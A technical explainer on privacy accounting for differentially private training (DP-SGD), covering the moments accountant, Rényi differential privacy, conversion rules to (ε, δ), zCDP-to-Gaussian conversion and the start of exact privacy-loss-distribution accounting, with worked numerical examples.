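The proof requires the total log-moment K(λ), about Tq²λ²/σ², to be at most λε/2. The exponent K(λ) − λε is then at most −λε/2, so the proof also needs e^(−λε/2) to be at most δ, which holds when λ = 2 ln(1/δ)/ε. Substituting this λ into the bound on K(λ) gives the theorem with c₂ = 2, if we ignore the smaller terms. The cap on ε keeps λ within the range where the closed-form bound holds.

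Strong composition requires a larger σ than the moments accountant, by a factor of order √(ln(T/δ)). In the running example, T/δ is 10^9, so the factor is about 4.6, ignoring constants. Abadi and colleagues also describe the saving as a factor of √(ln(1/δ)) in ε and Tq in δ, where Tq is the number of times an average record is used in training (100 here).

With this accounting, they trained a handwritten-digit classifier on the MNIST dataset to 90%, 95% and 97% accuracy at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8, against 98.3% without privacy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, they reached 73% at ε = 8, against about 80% without privacy. For both CIFAR-10 results, they first trained the convolutional layers on a separate dataset that they treated as public. Their analysis assumed Poisson sampling but their code shuffled the data, so the stated values of ε do not strictly apply to the models they trained.

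Those values also cover only a single training run. Trying many settings and keeping the best model uses the data again each time. Adding up the log-moments of all the runs is valid but gives a large ε, about 15 for 100 copies of the running example. Abadi and colleagues, who tried at most a hundred settings, pointed instead to a selection theorem by Gupta and colleagues. Its privacy loss does not grow with the number of settings, although the chosen model may be slightly less accurate.

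### Where the method does badly

The moments accountant works best over many steps and can give loose bounds over a few. For a single step of the running example, amplification by sampling gives ε = 0.0223 at δ = 10^-9. A moments accountant that stops at λ = 32 cannot give an ε below 11.51/32 ≈ 0.36 at δ = 10^-5, even for a step that reveals nothing, because the tail term ln(1/δ)/λ alone is that large.

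Checking larger values of λ helps, but it does not remove the problem. Wang and colleagues compared the methods over 600,000 steps with a sampling rate of 0.001 and δ = 10^-8, using batches of fixed size. At first, the moments method gave a larger ε than strong composition and even basic composition. The researchers computed a lower bound on the moments, which showed that this came from the conversion to ε and δ, not from a loose estimate of K. The order reversed as the steps accumulated, and by the end the moments method gave an ε about ten times smaller than strong composition at σ = 5 and about 100,000 times smaller at σ = 1, where the strong composition bound had become meaningless.

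Wang and colleagues also removed the fixed list of λ values. Their accountant stores K as a formula, so it needs no numerical integration, and its memory use depends on the number of different kinds of step in a run, not the total number of steps. To find ε, it searches for the best λ by repeatedly halving an interval. The quantity (K(λ) + ln(1/δ))/λ first falls and then rises, as in the table above, so there is no false minimum for the search to find.

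## What is Rényi differential privacy, and how is one training step measured in it?

The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues added up the log-moments K(λ) over the training steps and reported only ε and δ. In *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017), Mironov proposed treating the tracked quantity as a privacy guarantee itself, which people can state, compare and add to the guarantees of other releases. Most of the mathematics carries over from the moments accountant under new names. Later work added an exact and fast formula for one step of DP-SGD.

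### Rényi divergence

The Rényi divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are. For an order α above 1 it is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P(y)/Q(y))^α],

where E_Q is the average over outputs y drawn from Q. Let P be the output distribution on one dataset and Q the distribution on an adjacent one. The ratio P/Q is then e^L, where L is the privacy loss. Multiplying by one factor of P/Q turns an average over Q into an average over P, so we can also write

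D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_P[e^((α−1)L)].

Dividing by α − 1 puts the divergence on the same scale as the privacy loss. If the loss always equalled c, the divergence would be c at every order.

A higher order α gives large losses more weight. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches the average privacy loss, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the largest possible loss. The divergence never falls as α rises. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) collects this and other standard properties. For the coin-flip survey, where the loss is ln 3 with probability 3/4 and −ln 3 otherwise, the divergence is 0.55 at order 1, 0.85 at order 2, 1.07 at order 10 and 1.10 (ln 3) at infinity.

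Higher orders give more weight to rare, large privacy losses. Suppose the privacy loss is practically zero, except that with probability one in a million it is 10. The average loss is 0.00001. The divergence is 0.022 at order 2, 3.1 at order 3, and 9.3 at order 20, which is close to the rare loss of 10.

### The guarantee

A procedure M satisfies Rényi differential privacy (RDP) of order α with bound R(α) if, for every adjacent pair of datasets D and D′,

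D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ R(α).

Mironov writes ε for the bound and calls this (α, ε)-RDP. This section uses R instead, to avoid confusion with the ε of (ε, δ)-differential privacy. At infinite order, RDP is the same as differential privacy with δ = 0, because both limit the largest possible privacy loss.

At a finite order, the guarantee depends on how likely an output was to begin with. Mironov proves that for any set S of outputs,

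Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ (e^R(α) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S])^((α−1)/α).

With a bound of 0.1 at order 10, the probability of an event can rise from 0.5 to at most 0.586 when one record changes. An event of probability 0.001 can become more than twice as likely, at 0.00218, and a one-in-a-million event more than four times as likely. This guarantee is harder to explain to the people in the dataset than a fixed factor, because they need to know the baseline risk to work out how much it could increase.

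In exchange, RDP rules out the worst kind of failure that a δ permits. The procedure described earlier produces, with probability δ, an output that could only occur if a certain record were present. The privacy loss of that output is infinite, so the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above 1, and the procedure has no RDP guarantee. An RDP guarantee also holds after any further processing of the output.

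### The same quantity as K(λ)

The average in the second formula for the divergence is the one the moments accountant uses, with λ = α − 1. Taking the largest value over adjacent datasets on both sides gives

(α − 1) · R(α) = K(α − 1),

a correspondence that Wang and colleagues state explicitly. The table in the previous section already contains the RDP curve of the running example: its column for the cost of the steps is K(λ)/λ, which is R(λ + 1). At λ = 19, for instance, the 0.645 is the run's approximate RDP bound at order 20.

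For the Gaussian mechanism without sampling, K(λ) = λ(λ + 1)μ²/2, where μ = Δ/σ. This follows from the average of e^(λL) for a normal variable L, which is e raised to λ times the mean plus λ²/2 times the variance. Setting λ = α − 1 and dividing by α − 1 gives

R(α) = αμ²/2 = αΔ²/(2σ²).

The curve is a straight line through the origin. One unsampled step of the running example has R(α) = α/32.

RDP bounds of the same order add up. If one release has bound R₁(α) and a later one has bound R₂(α), the two together have bound R₁(α) + R₂(α), even if the second was chosen after seeing the first output. The proof follows the same steps as the one for log-moments. If the releases are independent, their divergences for a given pair of distributions add exactly, so this step doesn't loosen the bound. Mironov describes the result as a privacy budget that is a curve instead of a number. If two teams each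 publish an RDP curve for the same people, anyone can add the curves, even if the teams never coordinated and used different versions of the dataset.

Bun and Steinke (2016) note in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* that finding the tightest total privacy guarantee for releases with different (ε, δ) pairs is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist.

### One number for a straight curve

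If the curve is a straight line through the origin, its slope describes it completely. Bun and Steinke define *ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy*, or ρ-zCDP, by the condition R(α) ≤ ρα at every order α above 1. The Gaussian mechanism satisfies this with equality at every order when ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). Their definition simplifies an earlier one by Dwork and Rothblum, which limited the mean of the privacy loss and its spread around that mean separately. Processing an output could weaken the earlier guarantee, but it cannot weaken zCDP.

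The values of ρ add under composition. For 10,000 unsampled steps at σ = 4, ρ = 10,000/32 = 312.5, which is also the average privacy loss we found earlier for that run. If one record has a guarantee of ρ, a group of k records has k²ρ. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so its ρ can be four times that of a single removal. The doubled sensitivity under replace adjacency gives the same factor, because ρ grows with the square of Δ.

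### From a training step to two distributions

Sampling makes the RDP curve nonlinear in α, so a single ρ no longer describes a step well. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019) derived the exact curve in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*. They assume Poisson sampling and add-or-remove adjacency, and measure everything in units of the clipping norm, so Δ = 1.

Earlier we assumed that the worst case is the one where all other gradients are zero. Mironov and colleagues prove this for the Rényi divergence.

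1. Fix which of the other records are in the batch. Given that choice, the output without the record is a normal distribution around some sum. With the record, it is a mixture of that distribution, with weight 1 − q, and a shifted copy, with weight q.
2. The true output distributions average over all possible choices of the other records, with the same probabilities in both cases. The Rényi divergence between two such averages is never larger than the divergence for the worst single choice, a property called quasi-convexity. So we can keep the worst choice and drop the rest.
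3. Move the sum to zero and rotate the axes, as for a single Gaussian release, so that only the coordinate along the record's gradient matters.
4. A gradient of length c below 1 is equivalent to one of length 1 with noise σ/c, which is more noise. Anyone could produce that output by adding noise to the full-length case, and processing an output cannot increase the divergence. The worst gradient therefore has length exactly 1.

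What remains are two one-dimensional distributions,

N(0, σ²) and (1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(1, σ²).

This reduction is hard to check by machine. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) covers RDP in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, but includes only a rough bound for noisy gradient descent. According to the draft, the obstacle is connecting the inequality for the two mixtures to the mechanism as a whole. The draft leaves the tight bound to future work.

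### One direction always dominates

The divergence of P from Q generally differs from that of Q from P, so the moments accountant computed two integrals, E₁ and E₂, and used the larger. Mironov and colleagues prove that E₂, which compares the mixture with the plain normal distribution, is at least as large as E₁ at every order and sampling rate.

The proof uses the fact that replacing an output z with 1 − z swaps the two normal distributions N(0, σ²) and N(1, σ²). For every pair z and 1 − z, the combined contribution to E₂ is at least the combined contribution to E₁. A Rényi accountant therefore has to compute only E₂, which is much easier to expand than E₁, because E₁ has the mixture in the denominator. The argument applies to any noise with the same symmetry, including Laplace noise.

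### The binomial sum

As before, r is the ratio of the two normal densities, N(1, σ²) over N(0, σ²), and E₂ is the average of ((1 − q) + q·r)^α when z follows N(0, σ²). If α is a whole number, the binomial theorem expands this power into terms in r^k. The average of r^k is the unsampled Gaussian result at order k, e^((k−1)·k/(2σ²)), so

E₂ = Σ (α choose k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^((k²−k)/(2σ²)), for k from 0 to α,

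and R(α) = ln(E₂)/(α − 1).

The weights are the probabilities of getting k heads in α tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q, so E₂ is the average of e^((k²−k)/(2σ²)) over the number of heads. The factor is 1 when k is 0 or 1, so only terms with k ≥ 2 add privacy loss.

For the running example at order 20, the terms for k = 2, 3 and 4 raise the sum above 1 by 0.00102, 0.00020 and 0.00002 respectively, so E₂ is 1.00124. R(20) is then 6.53 × 10^-5 for one step, or 0.653 for 10,000 steps. Adding the tail term ln(10^5)/19 = 0.606 gives 1.26, the published value.

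Fractional orders matter when the best order is small. With σ = 1 instead of 4, the running example gives ε = 7.47 at order 4 and 7.57 at order 5, and the best order lies between them. For a fractional α the binomial expansion has infinitely many terms, and it converges only if the part being raised to higher and higher powers is the smaller of the two. Mironov and colleagues therefore split the outputs at the point where (1 − q) and q·r are equal, which is

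z₁ = ½ + σ² · ln(1/q − 1).

Below z₁ they expand in powers of q·r, and above it in powers of 1 − q. Computing each term then requires only the area under part of a normal curve, and the program adds terms until they become negligible. In the running example, z₁ is 74, more than 18 standard deviations from zero.

### Where the curve turns upward

The last term of the binomial sum, k = α, corresponds to all heads. Its probability q^α is minuscule, but its factor e^((α²−α)/(2σ²)) grows with the square of α in the exponent. Together they equal 1 when

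α = 1 + 2σ² · ln(1/q),

and past that order they grow explosively. The table shows R(α) for one step at q = 0.01, next to the value α/(2σ²) for a step that uses every record.

| Order α | σ = 4, sampled | σ = 4, all records | σ = 1, sampled | σ = 1, all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0000064 | 0.063 | 0.00017 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.000016 | 0.16 | 0.00047 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.000032 | 0.31 | 0.038 | 5 |
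| 20 | 0.000065 | 0.63 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.00035 | 3.1 | 45 | 50 |
| 150 | 0.061 | 4.7 | 70 | 75 |

At σ = 4, the bound grows almost linearly with the order up to about 140, then turns sharply upward at 148. By order 150, it is more than a hundred times what the linear trend would give. At σ = 1, the turn comes at order 10. Sampling divides the bound by thousands at orders well below the turn, but only subtracts about ln(1/q), or 4.6, from the unsampled bound at orders well above it.

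Wang and colleagues found the same change of regime for fixed-size batches, at the order where q·α·e^(R₀(α)) reaches about 1. Here R₀ is the bound without sampling. In the running example this would be order 34, which is a conservative estimate for Poisson sampling, because the exact sum stays close to its line for another hundred orders.

The turn in the sampled curve also explains why sampling does not improve a zCDP guarantee. zCDP requires R(α) ≤ ρα at every order, and at very high orders the sampled curve climbs almost as steeply as the unsampled one, so the smallest valid ρ is 1/(2σ²), the same as with no sampling. Mironov and colleagues also discuss truncated zCDP, which avoids this problem by imposing the limit only up to some maximum order.

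For the running example the turn is harmless, because the best order is about 20. With little noise it becomes the main constraint. Reading ε off the curve at order α adds a tail term of ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), so an accountant that cannot go past the turn cannot get ε much below

ln(1/δ) / (2σ² · ln(1/q)),

however short the run. At q = 0.01 and δ = 10^-5, this floor is 0.08 for σ = 4, 1.25 for σ = 1 and 5 for σ = 0.5. Take 100 steps at σ = 1. If the curve stayed straight, order 38 would give ε ≈ 0.64. The actual curve forces the accountant to stop near order 9, where ε is about 1.6.

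### A closed-form bound

For proofs, a formula is more useful than a sum. Mironov and colleagues show that one step satisfies

R(α) ≤ 2q²α/σ²

if q ≤ 1/5, σ ≥ 4, and α satisfies two upper limits. With L* = ln(1 + 1/(q(α − 1))), these are

α ≤ ½σ²L* − 2 ln σ, and

α ≤ (½σ²L*² − ln 5 − 2 ln σ) / (L* + ln(qα) + 1/(2σ²)).

The limits keep α safely below the turn. The proof splits the integral E₂ into two parts. The expansion bounds the part where the density ratio is moderate by 1.1 · q²α(α − 1)/σ², and the limits on α keep the far right tail below 0.9 · q²α(α − 1)/σ². Adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

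The running example barely meets the bound's conditions, with σ exactly 4 and orders up to 14 allowed. The bound is nearly four times the true curve for this example, because the exact leading term is close to q²α/(2σ²). Using the bound for accounting would give ε ≈ 2.5 instead of 1.26. That ε is still a valid guarantee because the bound has no unspecified remainder, unlike the closed form of Abadi and colleagues.

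### Sampling any mechanism

The results above assume Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues proved a bound for any procedure with a known RDP curve when it runs on a random batch of fixed size, under replace adjacency. Their formula is also a sum over k from 2 to α, with q^k · (α choose k) multiplied by a factor that depends on the procedure only through its unsampled bound at order k. They show that no general formula can improve on it by more than a constant factor at low orders. They also found that the upward turn depends on the procedure. A sampled Gaussian release returns to its unsampled curve at high orders, but for Laplace noise and randomized response, whose privacy losses have a maximum, the curve levels off at a value roughly proportional to q.

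### The accountant as a program

A Rényi accountant can implement these formulas in a short program. TensorFlow's *Source code for dp_accounting.rdp.rdp_privacy_accountant* (2021) keeps one running total per order. The default list has 156 orders: 1.1 to 10.9 in steps of 0.1, the whole numbers from 11 to 63, and then 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. For each kind of training step, the program computes R(α) at every order, using the binomial sum for whole numbers, the two-part series for fractions, and α/(2σ²) if q = 1. It multiplies each value by the number of such steps and adds the result to that order's total. It then converts the totals to values of ε and returns the smallest, as the moments accountant did.

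Computing the privacy loss of ten thousand identical steps takes no more work than computing it for one. The program does its sums in logarithms because the raw values can be too large for standard floating-point numbers, which overflow at about e^709. At order 1,024 and σ = 4, the last binomial term contains e^32,736.

Every order gives a valid ε, so leaving one out can make the answer too large but never too small. The program can therefore set an order's bound to infinity and continue with the others when a fractional series fails to converge within 1,000 terms. A coarse list of orders is often enough. Mironov compared 13 fixed orders with the best possible choice over up to 100 rounds of a mechanism that combined randomized response, Laplace noise and Gaussian noise, and the bounds were nearly identical.

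Other kinds of release can go into the same totals, as long as the program has an RDP formula for them. A formula is valid only for a particular combination of sampling and adjacency, and the program checks this. Poisson sampling under replace adjacency produces an error instead of a number. Fixed-size batches have their own formula, which the program accepts only under replace adjacency, the setting for which Bok (2026) derived a smaller Rényi bound in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*

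## What is lost in converting a Rényi bound to epsilon and delta?

A Rényi accountant outputs a list of bounds, one for each order. In the running example, the bound at order 20 is 0.653. Most papers state guarantees as ε and δ, so the accountant has to convert the list, and the choice of conversion rule changes the reported ε by about 20% in this example.

An (ε, δ) guarantee also has a direct meaning that a Rényi bound lacks. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy* (Balle, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who reduces the output to a yes-or-no guess about the record. (ε, δ)-differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on how low the error rates of all such guesses can be. A Rényi bound has no such equivalent, because reducing the output to a yes or no, or to any other fixed number of categories, can lose some of the divergence.

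The conversion loses accuracy because a Rényi guarantee only gives upper bounds on the log-moments of the privacy loss, while their exact values would determine its whole distribution. Each order gives one inequality about the tail of the privacy loss. Many mechanisms satisfy all these inequalities, so the converted ε has to be valid for the worst of them.

### Mironov's rule

Let x be the probability of some set of outputs without the record and y its probability with the record. As we saw earlier, an RDP bound of R at order α implies y ≤ (e^R · x)^((α−1)/α). Mironov turns this into an (ε, δ) guarantee by considering two cases.

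1. If e^R · x is greater than δ^(α/(α−1)), write the right-hand side as e^R · x · (e^R · x)^(−1/α). The last factor is less than δ^(−1/(α−1)), so y is at most e^R · δ^(−1/(α−1)) · x.
2. Otherwise, the right-hand side is at most δ, so y ≤ δ.

In both cases y ≤ e^ε · x + δ, where

ε = R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

With λ = α − 1, this is the moments accountant's conversion, and the accountant again keeps the smallest result over all orders.

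If the RDP curve is a straight line ρα, the best order is 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/ρ) and the result is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

A single Gaussian release with μ = 1 has ρ = 0.5. At δ = 10^-5, the best Rényi order is 5.8 and the conversion rule gives ε = 5.30. The exact formula for the Gaussian mechanism gives ε = 4.38.

### The sharper rule

Mironov proves that y is at most the larger of e^ε · x and δ. This is stronger than necessary, because the definition of differential privacy only requires y to be at most their sum. Balle and colleagues use this slack to find a smaller ε.

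Suppose an event has probability x on one dataset and y on a neighboring dataset. The RDP bound puts every possible point (x, y) on or below the curve y = (e^R · x)^((α−1)/α), which bends downward. An (ε, δ) guarantee puts them on or below a straight line that starts at height δ and has slope e^ε. The guarantee therefore follows if the line never falls below the curve. Mironov's line is higher than necessary. Where e^ε · x equals δ, the curve has height δ but the line has height 2δ. We can therefore lower the slope, and with it ε, until the line just touches the curve.

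A tangent to this curve meets the vertical axis at 1/α times the height of the point where it touches. To start at height δ, it has to touch the curve at height αδ. Its slope at that point gives

ε = R(α) + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(δα)/(α − 1).

With the sharper rule, the best order for the release with μ = 1 is 5.4 and ε is 4.73. This removes a little over 60% of the gap between 5.30 and the exact value of 4.38.

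*The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, 2020) proves the same rule through the privacy loss L, which shows more clearly where the improvement comes from. The smallest valid δ is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)), so an output whose loss is only slightly above ε adds only a small fraction of its probability to δ. Mironov's rule can also be proved by bounding the probability that L exceeds ε, which counts the full probability of every such output.

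To bound the average, Canonne and colleagues look for the smallest constant c such that c · e^((α−1)L) is never below max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)). The two curves touch where L is ln(α/(α − 1)) above ε, at a height of 1/α. The older argument needs an exponential that already has height 1 at L = ε. For a given ε and order, the sharper rule therefore multiplies δ by

(1/α) · (1 − 1/α)^(α−1).

At order 20 this factor is 0.019, so δ is about 53 times smaller. The improvement in ε is smaller, because ε depends on δ only through the logarithm of δ divided by α − 1.

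### What the improvement is worth in training

In the running example, the sharper rule lowers ε from 1.26 to about 1.04. The noise, sampling rate and number of steps have not changed, and neither has the RDP curve. The best order moves from 20 to 17, where the terms are

0.554 − 0.061 + 0.542 = 1.035.

Under the sharper rule, the run could instead continue to about 14,300 steps before ε reached 1.26.

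The same comparison for one Gaussian release, with δ = 10^-5 and a sensitivity of 1, is as follows.

| | Mironov's rule | Sharper rule | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε when σ = 1 | 5.30 | 4.73 | 4.38 |
| σ needed for ε = 1 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 3.73 |

For a single release at ε = 1, a Rényi analysis using Mironov's older conversion rule needs slightly more noise than the classical Gaussian formula from 2014, which gives 4.84.

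The sharper rule also helps with very short runs. For a moments accountant that stops at λ = 32, it lowers the smallest possible ε from 0.36 to 0.22. At extremely high orders the formula can give a negative number, and the accountant then returns ε = 0.

### The best rule for a single order

The sharper rule still discards some information because its curve comes from only part of the RDP inequality. In *A Better Bound Gives a Hundred Rounds*, Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues (2020) found the best possible conversion from a bound at one order. They used a theorem from information theory to show that checking mechanisms with two possible outputs is enough.

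Call one of the two outputs an alarm. Suppose it has probability p when the record is present and (p − δ) · e^(−ε) when it is absent. These two probabilities use up an (ε, δ) guarantee exactly. Asoodeh and colleagues compute the Rényi divergence of this pair and minimize it over p, which gives

R = ε + min over p of ln[ p^α (p − δ)^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α (e^ε − p + δ)^(1−α) ] / (α − 1).

If a mechanism's Rényi bound at order α is at most this R, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-private. For any larger bound, some mechanism satisfies the bound but is not (ε, δ)-private.

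The first term inside the logarithm comes from the alarm and the second from its absence. If we drop the second term, the minimum is at p = αδ and the formula becomes the sharper rule of Balle and colleagues. The second term is tiny at the values of δ that people use in training. Including it lowers ε by about 0.000001 for the release with μ = 1 and by about 0.00001 in the running example.

Canonne and colleagues implemented both rules and found very similar results, but the optimal formula was numerically unstable at small δ, so the simpler rule is more practical. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (Sato, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs of Mironov's rule, the sharper rule and a closed-form approximation to the optimal one. The approximation was much harder to prove than the other two.

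Asoodeh and colleagues compared their conversion with Mironov's rule on repeated Gaussian releases with σ = 20 and δ = 10^-5, without sampling. Their ε was smaller by up to 0.75 over 1,000 iterations. At any fixed ε above 6, their conversion allowed about 100 more iterations, the "hundred rounds" in the paper's title. At ε = 6, it allowed about 600 iterations instead of 500.

The sharper rule gives nearly all of this improvement. After 1,000 iterations, it lowers ε by 0.76, from 8.84 under Mironov's rule to 8.08.

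Asoodeh and colleagues also tested noisy gradient descent with q = 0.001 and σ = 4, where their conversion often allowed more than a hundred extra epochs. They estimated the loss per step with the leading term of the closed-form bound of Abadi and colleagues, which is almost twice the true value at this noise level. The comparison between the two conversions is still informative, but the reported epoch counts for a given ε are too low.

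### Using every order at once

An accountant has bounds at many orders, and combining them might work better than converting each one separately and keeping the smallest ε. In *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*, Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026) establish the best way to combine them, proving a conjecture Zhu, Dong and Wang made in 2022.

Their argument works with the attacker's two error rates. Let a be the fraction of absent records that the attacker wrongly flags as present, and b the fraction of present records that the attacker misses. For orders above 1, an RDP bound requires

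a^α (1 − b)^(1−α) + (1 − a)^α b^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)·R(α)),

and the same inequality with a and b exchanged. These conditions define a region of error rates that an attacker could achieve. A pair (a, b) is possible only if it lies in the region for every order, so the best combination is the intersection of all the regions. For each a, this means computing the smallest b that each order allows and taking the largest of those values.

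The proof that no rule can do better is short.

1. Choose any point (a, b) on the boundary of the intersection.
2. Build a mechanism with two outputs, an alarm and no alarm. The alarm has probability a if the record is absent and 1 − b if it is present. This is a form of randomized response, the coin-flip survey technique.
3. The Rényi divergence between these two distributions is exactly the quantity that the inequalities limit. Since the point lies in every region, the mechanism satisfies the RDP bound at every order.
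4. An attacker who trusts the alarm has error rates of exactly a and b. A conversion rule that excluded this point would therefore be wrong for this mechanism.

We can build such a mechanism for the Gaussian release with μ = 1, whose RDP curve is α/2. The alarm has probability 5.4 × 10^-5 with the record and 3.9 × 10^-7 without it. To within about a millionth, the mechanism's own RDP curve stays at or below α/2 at every order and reaches it at order 5.4. The mechanism's exact ε at δ = 10^-5 is 4.73, the same value the sharper rule gives.

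Therefore, no conversion that uses only the curve α/2 can give an ε below 4.73. To reach 4.38, a conversion must also use the fact that the noise is Gaussian. The same construction shows that the limit for the running example is about 1.04. In both examples, intersecting all the regions gives the same ε as applying the sharper rule at the best order.

### Orders below 1

Mironov defined RDP for orders above 1, but the Rényi divergence also exists for orders between 0 and 1. Riess and colleagues include orders from 0.5 upward. Orders below 0.5 add no further constraint, because swapping the two distributions turns an order α into 1 − α, where the constraint is at least as strong.

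These low orders matter when the attacker's error rates are large. For the release with μ = 1, if the attacker's two error rates are equal, the true minimum for each is 30.9%. The bounds at order 1 and above prove only that each is at least 26.0%, and adding the bound at order 0.5 raises this to 26.5%. At δ = 10^-5, the low orders do not affect ε in this example, because the order that determines ε is 5.4.

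The remaining difference between 26.5% and 30.9% is the looseness that Riess and colleagues report for the Gaussian mechanism. Their conversion is the best when we know only a mechanism's RDP curve, but the Gaussian mechanism is more private than the worst mechanism with the same curve. For symmetric randomized response, which reports the true bit with the same probability whether that bit is 0 or 1, the conversion recovers the exact trade-off between the two errors.

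Riess and colleagues suggest using about one hundred orders between 0.5 and 100, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Computing the whole curve at a thousand values of a takes a few hundred milliseconds.

### From ρ to μ

Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) and μ-Gaussian differential privacy each have a single parameter, ρ and μ respectively. The Gaussian mechanism satisfies both, with ρ = μ²/2. Every μ-Gaussian guarantee implies zCDP with this ρ, but the converse does not hold.

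In November 2026, Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, found the smallest μ that a given ρ guarantees. First solve

ρ = t · tanh(t/2)

for t, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Then

μ = 2Φ⁻¹(1/(1 + e^(−t))).

The worst mechanism is again symmetric randomized response, this time reporting the true answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The coin-flip survey reports it with probability 3/4, so t = ln 3, ρ = 0.55 and μ = 1.35. A Gaussian release with the same ρ has a μ of 1.05.

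Chen and colleagues show that μ lies between √(πρ) and √(8ρ), approaching the lower limit when ρ is small and the upper limit when it is large. Converting a μ-Gaussian guarantee to zCDP and back therefore at most doubles μ. The two definitions are thus equivalent up to a constant factor, although a factor of two is large for a privacy parameter.

The conversion is useful for reporting μ when only ρ is known, but it is a poor way to find ε. For the release with μ = 1, converting to ρ = 0.5 and back gives μ = 1.28, which corresponds to an ε of about 5.9 at δ = 10^-5. Even Mironov's rule gives a smaller ε, 5.30. The converted μ is larger than the original because it has to be valid at every pair of error rates, including those where randomized response is much less private than the Gaussian mechanism.

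Converting each release to μ before combining them gives a tighter bound than adding up ρ first, because, as Chen and colleagues prove, μ² rises faster than in proportion to ρ. For example, in 10,000 steps at σ = 4 with every record in every batch (sampling does not improve a zCDP guarantee), each step has ρ = 1/32. Converting each step and then combining the values of μ gives a total of 31.4. Adding up ρ first gives 312.5, which converts to μ = 49.7. The true value, calculated directly from the Gaussian noise, is 25.

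## How does exact accounting work?

In the running example, no conversion rule can get ε below about 1.04 from the Rényi curve alone, because some mechanism with the same curve has an ε that large. Exact accountants avoid this limit by keeping the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss instead of its moments, and calculating δ from that distribution. The calculation is numerical, but its error can be as small as the user wants.

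### From the loss distribution to δ

The *privacy loss distribution* lists every value that the privacy loss L can take, with its probability when the output comes from D. As in the exact Gaussian formula, only outputs with L above ε count toward δ. An output whose probability is P(o) under D and Q(o) under D′ adds P(o) − e^ε · Q(o), which equals P(o) · (1 − e^(ε−L)). Adding up gives the average that Canonne and colleagues used to prove the sharper conversion rule:

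δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L))].

This formula depends only on the distribution of L, so the accountant can track that distribution instead of the outputs. The quantity is also called the *hockey-stick divergence* between P and Q at γ = e^ε, because the graph of max(0, x − γ) is flat and then rises in a straight line.

The coin-flip survey has a loss of ln 3 with probability 3/4 and −ln 3 with probability 1/4. If the same person answers twice, with fresh coins each time, the total loss is 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20 with probability 9/16, zero with probability 6/16 and −2.20 with probability 1/16. At ε = 2, only the largest loss exceeds ε, so δ = (9/16) · (1 − e^(2−2.20)) ≈ 0.10. The same distribution gives δ for every other ε, including δ = 0 at ε = 2.20.

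A loss distribution can also include a positive probability of infinite loss, for outputs that could only occur if the record were present. A procedure with such a distribution has no Rényi guarantee, but an exact accountant tracks the probability of infinite loss and adds it to δ.

### The worst case for every ε at once

A loss distribution describes one pair of adjacent datasets, but the privacy guarantee has to hold for every pair. Early work on exact accounting left the analyst to find the worst pair. A single worst pair may not exist, because one pair can be the worst at ε = 1 and another at ε = 3. Even if each step has a worst pair, combining those pairs does not obviously give the worst case for the whole run.

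Zhu, Dong and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function*, solved this by dropping the requirement that the two distributions come from real datasets. They call (P, Q) a *dominating pair* for a mechanism if, at every γ ≥ 0, the hockey-stick divergence of P from Q is at least as large as the divergence between the mechanism's output distributions on any two adjacent datasets. They prove that every mechanism has a dominating pair whose divergence is the smallest that meets this condition at every γ, and that P and Q can be distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1, however complicated the mechanism's output is.

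Dominating pairs also compose. If (P, Q) dominates one step and (P′, Q′) dominates the next, then (P × P′, Q × Q′) dominates the two steps together, where P × P′ means independent draws from P and P′. This holds even if the second step depends on the first one's output, as each gradient in training does. The domination condition has to cover γ below 1, which corresponds to negative ε, because a step with a negative loss still affects the total.

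The theorem requires each step's dominating pair to be valid whatever the earlier steps released. It therefore doesn't cover an analyst who looks at the first 5,000 updates and then decides how much noise to use for the rest. *Connect the Dots* (Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues, 2022) listed this as an open problem for exact accounting and noted that Rényi methods could already handle it, though with loose bounds.

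For DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, the dominating pairs consist of N(0, σ²) and the mixture (1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(1, σ²). Removing a record makes the mixture P and the plain normal distribution Q, and adding a record swaps them. Zhu and colleagues recommend running the whole calculation for each case and keeping the larger δ. They point out that earlier exact accountants computed only the removal case, so their guarantees did not strictly cover adding a record. A Rényi accountant can skip the calculation for adding a record because Mironov and colleagues proved that removal always gives the larger Rényi divergence.

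### Adding up 10,000 losses

The dominating pairs of different steps are independent, so the total loss is a sum of independent random variables. The probability that two losses add up to s is the probability that the first is a times the probability that the second is s − a, summed over every a. This operation is a *convolution*, and it takes about n² multiplications if we store the distribution on a grid of n points.

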